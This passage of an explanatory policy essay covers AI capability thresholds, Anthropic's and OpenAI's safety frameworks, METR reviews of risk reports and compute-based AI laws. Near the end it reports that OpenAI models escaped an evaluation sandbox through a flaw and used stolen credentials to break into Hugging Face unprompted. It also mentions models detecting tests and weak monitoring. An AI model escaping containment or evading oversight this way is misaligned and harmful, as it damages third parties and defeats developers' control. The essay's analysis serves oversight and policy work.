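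Models seem to lack judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that all six, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, fell short of the organization's standard for an employee.

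These gaps reduce some dangers more than others. Automating a company's research requires good judgment about which ideas to pursue, so a model with high scores may be further from that stage than it looks. An attacker who uses AI to search for software flaws needs much less judgment, because it is easy to tell whether a break-in worked and the agent can fail a hundred times before it succeeds. Discounting every test score because office work is messy would therefore be a mistake, particularly for the cybersecurity thresholds.

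### Do the errors lean one way?

Since 2021, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress on tests with checkable answers. The same pattern appears in Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament and Todd's scoring. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat it as a general feature of the field, in which safety measures lag because capabilities often appear sooner than experts expect. The forecasting errors were largest for specific achievements in mathematics and among people who relied on long-run historical patterns instead of recent AI results.

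However, the people who expected the fastest progress have often overestimated it. In early 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw reasonable arguments that a huge expansion of reinforcement learning could bring models to a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Progress was also slower than in *AI 2027* for more than a year, until METR's estimate suggested that AI was already speeding up research about five months earlier than in the scenario. A planner who had responded to the underestimates of 2022 by always choosing the fastest forecast would have expected too much progress in 2025.

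Predictions about jobs and productivity have mostly erred by expecting change too soon, though many important ones can't be checked yet. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030. Forecasters who look only at what a model can do in a test leave out the employers, laws and customers that also shape AI's effects.

Past errors are too uneven to correct with a fixed adjustment, such as moving every expert date forward by a third. The superforecasters' date for the Olympiad was ten years too late, while Cotra's forecast of time horizons looks nearly right. A range of dates is more useful. Todd found that events that company leaders predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. A regulator could have a test ready by the early date and keep the staff and money for it until the late one. If the ability comes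 late, the preparation sits idle for a year, which is usually much less harmful than having no test when the ability comes early.

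## Can developers tell when a stage has been reached, and do they act on it?

Tests don't always show whether a model has reached a stage. In May 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 for the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model with that ability needed the company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had the ability, and applied the protections anyway.

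### Why Anthropic activated its third level

The company concentrated on biological weapons. In its most realistic test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring one. A control group used only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. In the models' system card, a document on their abilities and risks, Anthropic reports average scores of 25% for the control group and 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4. The ratio of the two scores, which the company calls uplift, was 2.53.

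Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was in the acceptable range, but the trial was too small to be conclusive. Each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. If the two averages were off by that much in opposite directions, the true uplift could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, a range that includes both of Anthropic's limits. Also, because the control group averaged 25%, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4, so no model could have reached 5 in this trial. Anthropic did have an alternative danger mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8.

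The other tests gave mixed answers.

| Test | Result that would cause concern | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 80%; below 50% would rule the ability out | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | At or above the experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, like the previous model |
| Questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 |
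| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | No complete success |
| Four parts of a laboratory benchmark | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also spent three days questioning the models. They found substantially more risk in some steps toward building a weapon, but also mistakes in the models' answers that would have stopped many attackers.

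Anthropic's policy at the time resolved the ambiguity by putting the burden of proof on the company, which could use its ordinary protections only for a model sufficiently far below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model with an uplift of 1.70, met that standard. Claude Opus 4 did not, although nobody had shown that it was above the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger protections for Opus 4 as a precaution that the company might reverse after further tests.

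A company can afford to act on a doubtful result when its safeguards are nearly finished and fairly cheap, as Anthropic's were. Anthropic had outlined its planned safeguards in October 2024. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged that the model was below the threshold but that later ones might soon reach it, so it decided to protect its next top model whatever the tests showed. Acting on this forecast gave the staff about three months to prepare. The new protections included classifiers, which are AI models that read questions and answers and block dangerous ones. They also included limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which make it harder to steal the model weights because the file is very large. In early tests, the classifiers added only moderately to the cost of running a model.

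OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs programs for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. According to METR, the company had already described its research tool deep research, before safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could give a novice that kind of help, and it too described the classification as a precaution.

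A developer may announce a safeguard that does not cover all of its traffic. Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had recognized the stage in time and had the right safeguard, but for 11 months it failed to notice that some of its own traffic bypassed the classifiers. It disclosed the gap in August 2026. No capability test could have revealed the gap, because the failure was in how Anthropic applied the safeguard.

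### Why the results need so much judgment

The virology questions with images show how a test can stop being useful. Anthropic set the threshold for concern at the average score of human experts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed it, and Anthropic had still judged that model safe enough for ordinary protections, so the company learned little when Claude Opus 4 passed it too. Anthropic's tests of AI research later became less useful in the same way. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says the best task-based ones had saturated by August 2026. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

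A harder test doesn't help if nobody knows what score would count as passing. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, wrote questions about creative biological engineering on which it expected human experts to score about 10%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41% and Claude Opus 4 scored 45%, with margins of 8 to 10 points. Taken literally, both models were far better than experts, but Anthropic could not say what score would indicate an ability to design new weapons. It used the small difference between the models as weak evidence that little had changed. Anthropic also recognized that, under this method, a series of small steps can take a model across an important threshold while every step looks harmless.

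A model's abilities are also uneven. Claude Opus 4 matched or beat people at three parts of the laboratory benchmark but was far worse at interpreting figures. In the DNA test, models could produce designs that would assemble or designs that evaded screening, but no design that did both. An attacker needs every essential step to work, so one weakness might make a model harmless. But the next model might not have that weakness, or the attacker might get help with that step elsewhere. Anthropic was unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with written knowledge, and the experts it consulted disagreed.

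Test results depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the tests were unlikely to have missed much. Testers can't easily check this, because the evidence would be an ability they had failed to find. A sensible choice of which model version to test can also mislead them. For one virology task in 2025, Anthropic used versions that would not refuse dangerous requests, expecting these to reveal the most ability, but the finished versions with safety training scored higher.

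Models may also recognize that they are in a test and behave differently, a limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges.

These problems get worse near a threshold, where the answer matters most. Anthropic found that judging a model takes longer as it approaches a level of concern. The tests also don't measure the danger directly. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, questioned whether such tests show that an amateur could develop a weapon. Anthropic had already conceded part of this point, calling written planning trials much weaker stand-ins for real attacks, which also require materials, practical skill and persistence.

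A company can handle this uncertainty by treating any model it can't show to be safe as dangerous. That works once or twice, but if models reach the top scores on the tests well before they become dangerous, the company won't be able to use those tests to rule out danger in any later model. It will then have to choose between permanent precautions and accepting weaker evidence that a model is safe.

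### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

In 2026 Anthropic began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models and invited METR to review parts of them. In the August edition, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them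 think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR agreed with the rating but rejected much of the argument for it. This matters because an argument from limited capabilities won't hold for long. Anthropic's policy allows such an argument at first, while the risk is merely plausible, but calls for stronger evidence later. If METR is right, the company will need that evidence as soon as its models can do serious damage, and it doesn't have it yet.

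Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. An outside reviewer working from a company's own account can find weak reasoning in it but is less likely to find problems the company missed.

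METR (2026) had already found in May that the February edition of Anthropic's report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger. Anthropic then planned changes, and METR issued an updated review. The criticism improved the report, but by then the model in question had been in use for about three months.

### A threshold that depends on a forecast

Automated AI research is the hardest of these dangers to detect, because the warning sign is a change in the speed of progress. Anthropic has had a threshold for it since at least October 2024, and a model can cross that threshold in two ways. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the 2024 wording, and Anthropic's July 2026 policy contains the current wording.

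| | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing researchers | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost |
| Accelerating progress | Two years of progress in one, at the average pace of 2018 to early 2024 | Twice the rate that Anthropic would expect, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen, without much help from AI |
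| Evidence of acceleration | "observed or projected" | "observe or expect" |

Under the current wording, it must also be plausible that automated research caused a substantial part of the acceleration, and the trend must seem likely to produce even faster progress.

"Double the rate" here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If a company triples its training compute and makes its methods three times as efficient in a normal year, its effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity is a weaker condition, because twice as much research does not necessarily bring twice as much progress. Anthropic rewrote the definition in April 2026 after readers pointed out that it could mean either.

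For most of 2026, Anthropic said that its models were below the threshold. In July it reported that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and had not caused a dramatic acceleration. In August it wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Estimates of the speedup then rose quickly. Mowshowitz lists an estimate of at least 1.5 times the earlier rate in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 times in a later system card, and about 1.9 times from METR on November 5.

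On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly crossed what METR calls the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting on her colleagues' report, went further and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed.

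Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, in an amended filing for its public share offering. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, and said it had not relied on observations of current models. If METR's suspicion about July is correct, the declaration came almost four months late, which is about how long the time horizon takes to double at the latest rate.

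The time it takes to observe a change of pace helps explain the delay. Suppose capability scores normally rise by 15 points a year and the rate doubles to 30. After three months the faster trend is less than 4 points ahead, and a single score can be uncertain by more than that. After six months the gap is 7.5 points, which is easier to see, but by then the company has made a year's worth of normal progress. It also has to estimate how fast it would have advanced without AI, which nobody can observe. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR remained very unsure.

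A threshold triggered only by what has already been observed would therefore almost always come too late for this danger. Including expected progress is a sensible correction, but it makes the test depend partly on a forecast, which removes much of the appeal of if-then commitments. Two honest companies with the same data could reach opposite conclusions, and a less honest one could avoid its duties for months by claiming to expect a slowdown. Outsiders would have trouble proving it wrong, especially if it kept the underlying figures secret, as Anthropic did with most of its own.

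The effect of the declaration also depends on the duties that follow. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to do the following:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep central records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people or models
- assess its models' alignment systematically, and test whether its auditing methods work
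- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish the results in its risk reports, with at least one outside review

The policy recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It says each developer should make a strong argument that no outsider, even a leading state, and no insider, even the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this standard alone. Nothing on Anthropic's own list requires it to slow down, so its announced six-week delay before its next large pretraining run goes beyond the policy.

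### How the companies rewrote their schemes

Anthropic's policy once placed much stricter requirements on the company, which loosened them in several steps as its models improved. In 2024 it completed a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. On May 14, 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the level's security standard. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it had to protect against, but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insiders a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor. A critic judged it more harshly that month in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

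The largest change came on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0. Until then, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did, and to pause if it couldn't. The policy now lists the measures Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining at least the ASL-3 protections against biological misuse, and separately lists stricter recommendations for the whole industry. An appendix says Anthropic will aim to follow the stricter list if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Most of the new plans appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals GovAI quotes as "ambitious but achievable". The policy describes them as public goals against which the company will grade itself, not as hard commitments.

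Anthropic gave three main reasons, the most important being competition. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. The company admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Second, it argued that the science was too immature to specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. Third, it had found some of its early definitions badly drawn. In May 2026, for example, it revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to match the danger more closely. Under the current version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

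The argument about competition is serious, but it doesn't justify every part of the change. A company might lose little by pausing briefly if its rivals are months behind. Anthropic could also have adopted a rule, as METR proposed in 2023, that let it continue only after showing that a less careful rival was close. Instead, it removed the general commitment before the situation it feared had occurred. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate, but this doesn't commit it to pausing.

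OpenAI kept its requirement to halt but added a way to relax its safeguards. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are better than an unexplained exception, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

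In September 2026, soon after OpenAI placed Astra in the Critical stage, the company's head of global affairs wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, as its framework requires (Lehane, 2026). Lehane also asked for shared standards on when developers should do so, which suggests that OpenAI does not expect its own rule to be enough.

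Google DeepMind moved in the same direction earlier. The first version of its framework, from 2024, presented the company as a leader that would adopt measures and hope others followed. The February 2025 version describes its protocols as recommendations for the industry and says Google's adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It recommends strong protection for the weights of a model that could automate AI research, but doesn't commit Google to providing it if other developers don't. That version also added deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control, to the list of dangers, and by version 3.0 later that year the list included harmful manipulation.

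All three companies made some of their duties depend on what their rivals do, so each company is least restrained when the others are careless. That is also when its restraint would benefit the public most.

### Do the stages match?

A clause about rivals works only if companies can compare their stages. METR compared the policies of twelve developers in December 2025. Their wording on biological weapons differs in important ways.

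| Developer and stage | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background | Create or obtain weapons, and deploy them |
| OpenAI, High | People with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
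| Microsoft, High | Experts with a doctorate, or people with a scientific education | New threats for the experts, known threats for the others |
| Meta, outcome 1 | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Spread known weapons of medium impact |

A model might be able to help an expert invent a dangerous new pathogen but be bad at coaching beginners. Microsoft would class it as at least High, and OpenAI might class it as Critical. It would not meet Anthropic's definition for beginners, but it might meet the next one, which in 2025 concerned state weapons programs, depending on how much it helped those programs. If one of these companies released the model with light safeguards, the others could reasonably disagree about whether the model was high-risk.

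The policies also covered different dangers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon all had a category for automated AI research, while Meta's framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. A Meta model could therefore have greatly accelerated AI research without reaching any stage in Meta's scheme. Cohere and NVIDIA organized their policies more around particular uses than catastrophes.

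Nine of the twelve policies had capability thresholds, and nine had conditions for halting a release. Only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during tests. The other five, from Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, made it easier for a model to appear safe because of weak testing. xAI and Magic relied more than the others on numerical benchmarks. A fixed score makes it easier for outsiders to check whether a company has followed its rule, but a benchmark can saturate or fail to measure the dangerous capability, so a company could follow its rule and still release a dangerous model.

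### Does a stage that moves still bind anyone?

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to change a threshold once one of their models crosses it, but wants them to honor it. The objection is that a promise matters only when keeping it requires a sacrifice. If a company can redefine a stage as its models approach it, the scheme constrains the company only while compliance requires no sacrifice.

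On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating entry-level research work. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and by July a model had to be able to replace the entire research staff to reach the threshold. The threshold for acceleration probably rose too, since its baseline changed from the average rate of progress to the fastest sustained rate, which can't be slower. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since automating a junior job is a poor measure of danger if senior researchers still limit the pace of the work. But the company made the change when the old threshold was about to become burdensome, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision.

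Companies have redefined some stages out of reach, but they have acted on others. Anthropic activated ASL-3 without proof that it had to. It also wrote the sabotage risk reports required for crossing the old research threshold while it was still unsure whether it had crossed it. It later declared the acceleration threshold met, and OpenAI put Astra in its highest stage. The duties attached to the stages have changed more than the stages themselves. By the time Anthropic announced that AI was about to double its pace, the company had already replaced its promise to pause with plans for better security, monitoring and disclosure.

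In October, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained, among other criticisms, that version 3 of Anthropic's policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Dario Amodei replied that the policy needed flexibility, and pointed to sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including strong biological safeguards and a delay in releasing its Mythos model. These sacrifices count against the view that the company cares only about profit, but they don't answer Calvin's objection, because a government or a competitor can't tell from a record of good decisions what Anthropic will do next time.

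Schemes need revision, because a company that had kept every definition from 2023 would be running obsolete tests and ignoring dangers it had since discovered. But the same people build the model, judge whether it has reached a stage and decide whether to change the rule. Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. The reviewers can criticize a decision, as METR did, but they cannot reverse it. Anthropic's policy states that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

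## How lawmakers have set thresholds, and what happened when AI changed

When legislatures define the stages in a statute, a developer can't redefine one that its own model is about to reach, but the thresholds may stay in place long after the technology has changed. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have based most of their thresholds on training compute, but they have disagreed about who should be able to change them.

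### The 2023 executive order

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government about their training plans, protection of model weights and safety test results. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A specialized model may be dangerous even when trained with a small fraction of the computation used for a general one.

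Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. The line for them was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that rate would reach the threshold for general models in

10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

The government could therefore learn who was able to train a covered model before anyone did so.

Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the order's main threshold was above every model known at the time. The order's thresholds applied only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, which it was supposed to update regularly. The department had this power for almost 15 months but never changed the thresholds. It proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024, but had not finished it when President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

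The Trump administration then turned to removing obstacles to AI development, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. States continued to pass their own AI laws, and several kept Biden's threshold.

### Europe's rebuttable presumption

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets a threshold ten times lower and uses it as a starting point for deciding which general-purpose models have "systemic risk". These are models that match the abilities of the most advanced ones or have a comparable impact. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

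The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this class. The presumption works as follows:

1. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the line, or of learning that a model will pass it.
2. The developer may argue that this particular model poses no systemic risk, despite its compute.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument.
4. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

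When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission considers its size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users, among other things. It presumes that a model has a large effect on the European market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can therefore designate a small but very capable model even if it was trained efficiently.

The Commission can also change the threshold itself, and the Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. This is much faster than passing a new law, but officials still have to notice that the old threshold no longer works and agree on a better one.

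### What California vetoed and what it signed

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. The $100 million threshold was meant to exempt small companies if computing became cheap enough for them to afford 10^26 operations. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

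SB 1047 also had a procedure for updating its compute threshold. From 2027, a state agency would have set the threshold each year by regulation, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have had to choose a threshold that covered the models that posed a significant risk of critical harm.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his argument that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security" by focusing on the largest and most expensive models. He said smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Newsom also objected that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", according to an analysis of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, for the California Assembly.

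Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, and it took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later training, such as reinforcement learning, toward the total. Any developer that has trained such a model, or started to, must publish basic information about each new model and report certain incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that the law applies to only a handful of companies, and that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

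An early draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The final law took that power away. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether the legislature should change the definitions. The department has to consider:

- thresholds in federal law and international standards, matching a federal definition where that fits the law's purpose
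- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will apply to it
- how simple it is to determine who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

Most of the points on this list favor compute over tests of ability. The department could conclude that the 10^26 threshold misses many dangerous models and still find that every alternative does badly on the last three points.

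Replacing regulation with advice also adds delay. An ordinary California bill that passes in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, a year after the department's first recommendations are due. If training efficiency triples each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP when the department writes its advice would take about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP when the bill takes effect. The threshold in the law the governor signed is therefore harder to adjust than the one in the bill he vetoed, although he had asked for rules that keep pace with technology.

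| Measure | Compute line | Additional test | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None for models above the line | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25, as a presumption | Commission can exempt or add models | Commission, unless Parliament or governments object |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | State agency, with a board's approval |
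| SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Legislature, after yearly advice |

New York and Illinois followed California. New York first based the threshold in its RAISE Act on a developer's training spending, then amended the act to use California's revenue test. Both states also copied California's definition of a reportable incident word for word, so all three states have the same gap in their definitions.

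### What should the number keep up with?

After the veto, Newsom asked a group led by the computer scientists Li Fei-Fei and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to study how the state should regulate frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published in June, sorts thresholds by whether they measure the developer's size, the cost of building a model, the model's abilities or its effect on the world. It compares them by how early officials can tell whether a threshold has been met, how easy the measurement is and whether outsiders can verify it.

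The group considered compute the most attractive measure of cost for now, but advised combining it with other measures for most purposes. It was skeptical of general measures of company size, because a small company can build a powerful model and a large one may build nothing dangerous. Part of this objection applies to SB 53's revenue test, since a newcomer with billions of dollars from investors but no sales would escape the heavier duties however much compute it used.

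The report also advised lawmakers to choose a threshold that fits each policy's purpose, and to be ready to replace the measure itself as well as the number. SB 1047 required its agency to base the threshold on danger, while SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to keep pace with the frontier of AI development. These goals move a compute threshold in opposite directions.

Suppose both lines start at 10^26 FLOP. Using the rates given earlier, compute for the largest models grows fivefold a year and better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability to a third. After two years the lines would be at

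- frontier: 10^26 × 5² = 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP
- fixed level of danger: 10^26 / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The first is 225 times the second. Raising the threshold to keep the law focused on a few leading companies would exempt many models as capable as those the legislature originally worried about. Lowering it to cover those models will eventually bring in much smaller developers. Leaving it at 10^26 achieves neither goal. The first calculation assumes that leading models will keep using more compute, which Sam McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's recent models has already cast doubt on.

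### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an event occurred that California's lawmakers had partly anticipated in their law. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages.

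According to KQED's summary of OpenAI's account, the models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, might hold the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and other methods to break into its systems, taking more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, though nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

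Hugging Face detected the intruder, stopped it and announced the attack on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not yet released.

California officials concluded that the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The American Enterprise Institute's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company* reaches the same conclusion for New York and Illinois. The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company chose to disclose it.

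### Which condition kept it out?

Accounts of the reason differ. KQED cites the lack of deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, and says the law excludes safety evaluations of this kind. OpenAI later asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, which suggests the reason was that the model had not been released. The model may also have fallen below the law's compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

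The law is worded mainly in terms of harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) goes through the four kinds of incident a developer must report.

| Kind of incident | Condition | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights | Someone dies or suffers bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophe | More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or damage exceeds $1 billion | No |
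| Loss of control | Someone dies or suffers bodily injury | No injury, even if OpenAI lost control |
| Deception of the developer | A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, and materially increases catastrophic risk | Uncertain |

None of these conditions requires a company to have released the model. SB 53 includes a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision among the possible causes of a catastrophe. Lawmakers had therefore anticipated something like the July attack, but they required a report only if the damage was enormous.

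The last row is debatable. The models got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have been using every available means to finish the task, without trying to hide what they did. Arnold and Llerena also read the exclusion for evaluations more narrowly than KQED does. They think it covers only tests designed to produce deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. They consider the required increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because the attack did limited financial damage and hurt nobody.

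Neither KQED nor Arnold and Llerena give the compute threshold as the reason the July break-in was not reportable. The threshold could exclude a similar event from reporting in future, if the model involved took less than 10^26 operations to train. But lowering it would not have made the July break-in reportable, since a covered model can do a great deal of damage without injuring anyone or causing a billion dollars in losses.

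Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the definition is circular. Officials need details to judge whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk of catastrophe, but the law requires those details only after someone has decided that it did. Even then, a report needs little more than the date and a short description. It would not have to explain how strong the sandbox was, how long the agents were loose or whether anything similar had happened before.

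SB 1047 would probably have done better, because it required a report within 72 hours if an incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It gave a model acting without a user's request as one example. OpenAI might still have disputed that the risk had increased, but the duty to report would not have depended on anyone being injured. Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong and his work unfinished. By September, according to Pho, he was arguing that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

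The outcome was different under European law. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act, but they warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. One weak point is the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that it covers such evaluations, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, release status would matter more in Europe than it did in California, and the rules would be weakest during pre-release research and testing, when companies use their most capable models.

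### How lawmakers could widen reporting

In August, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask for changes to a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these narrowly, as conduct that could get past an outside company's security and compromise confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack but excludes, for example, an agent that sabotages its own developer's research.

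GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September, goes further by recommending that companies also report near misses, such as an agent escaping a sandbox but finding nothing to attack. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious events, rules about which records companies must keep, and ways to share the lessons with other developers. The EU does not require independent investigations or routine sharing, so other companies could still repeat OpenAI's mistake despite the EU's broader reporting rule.

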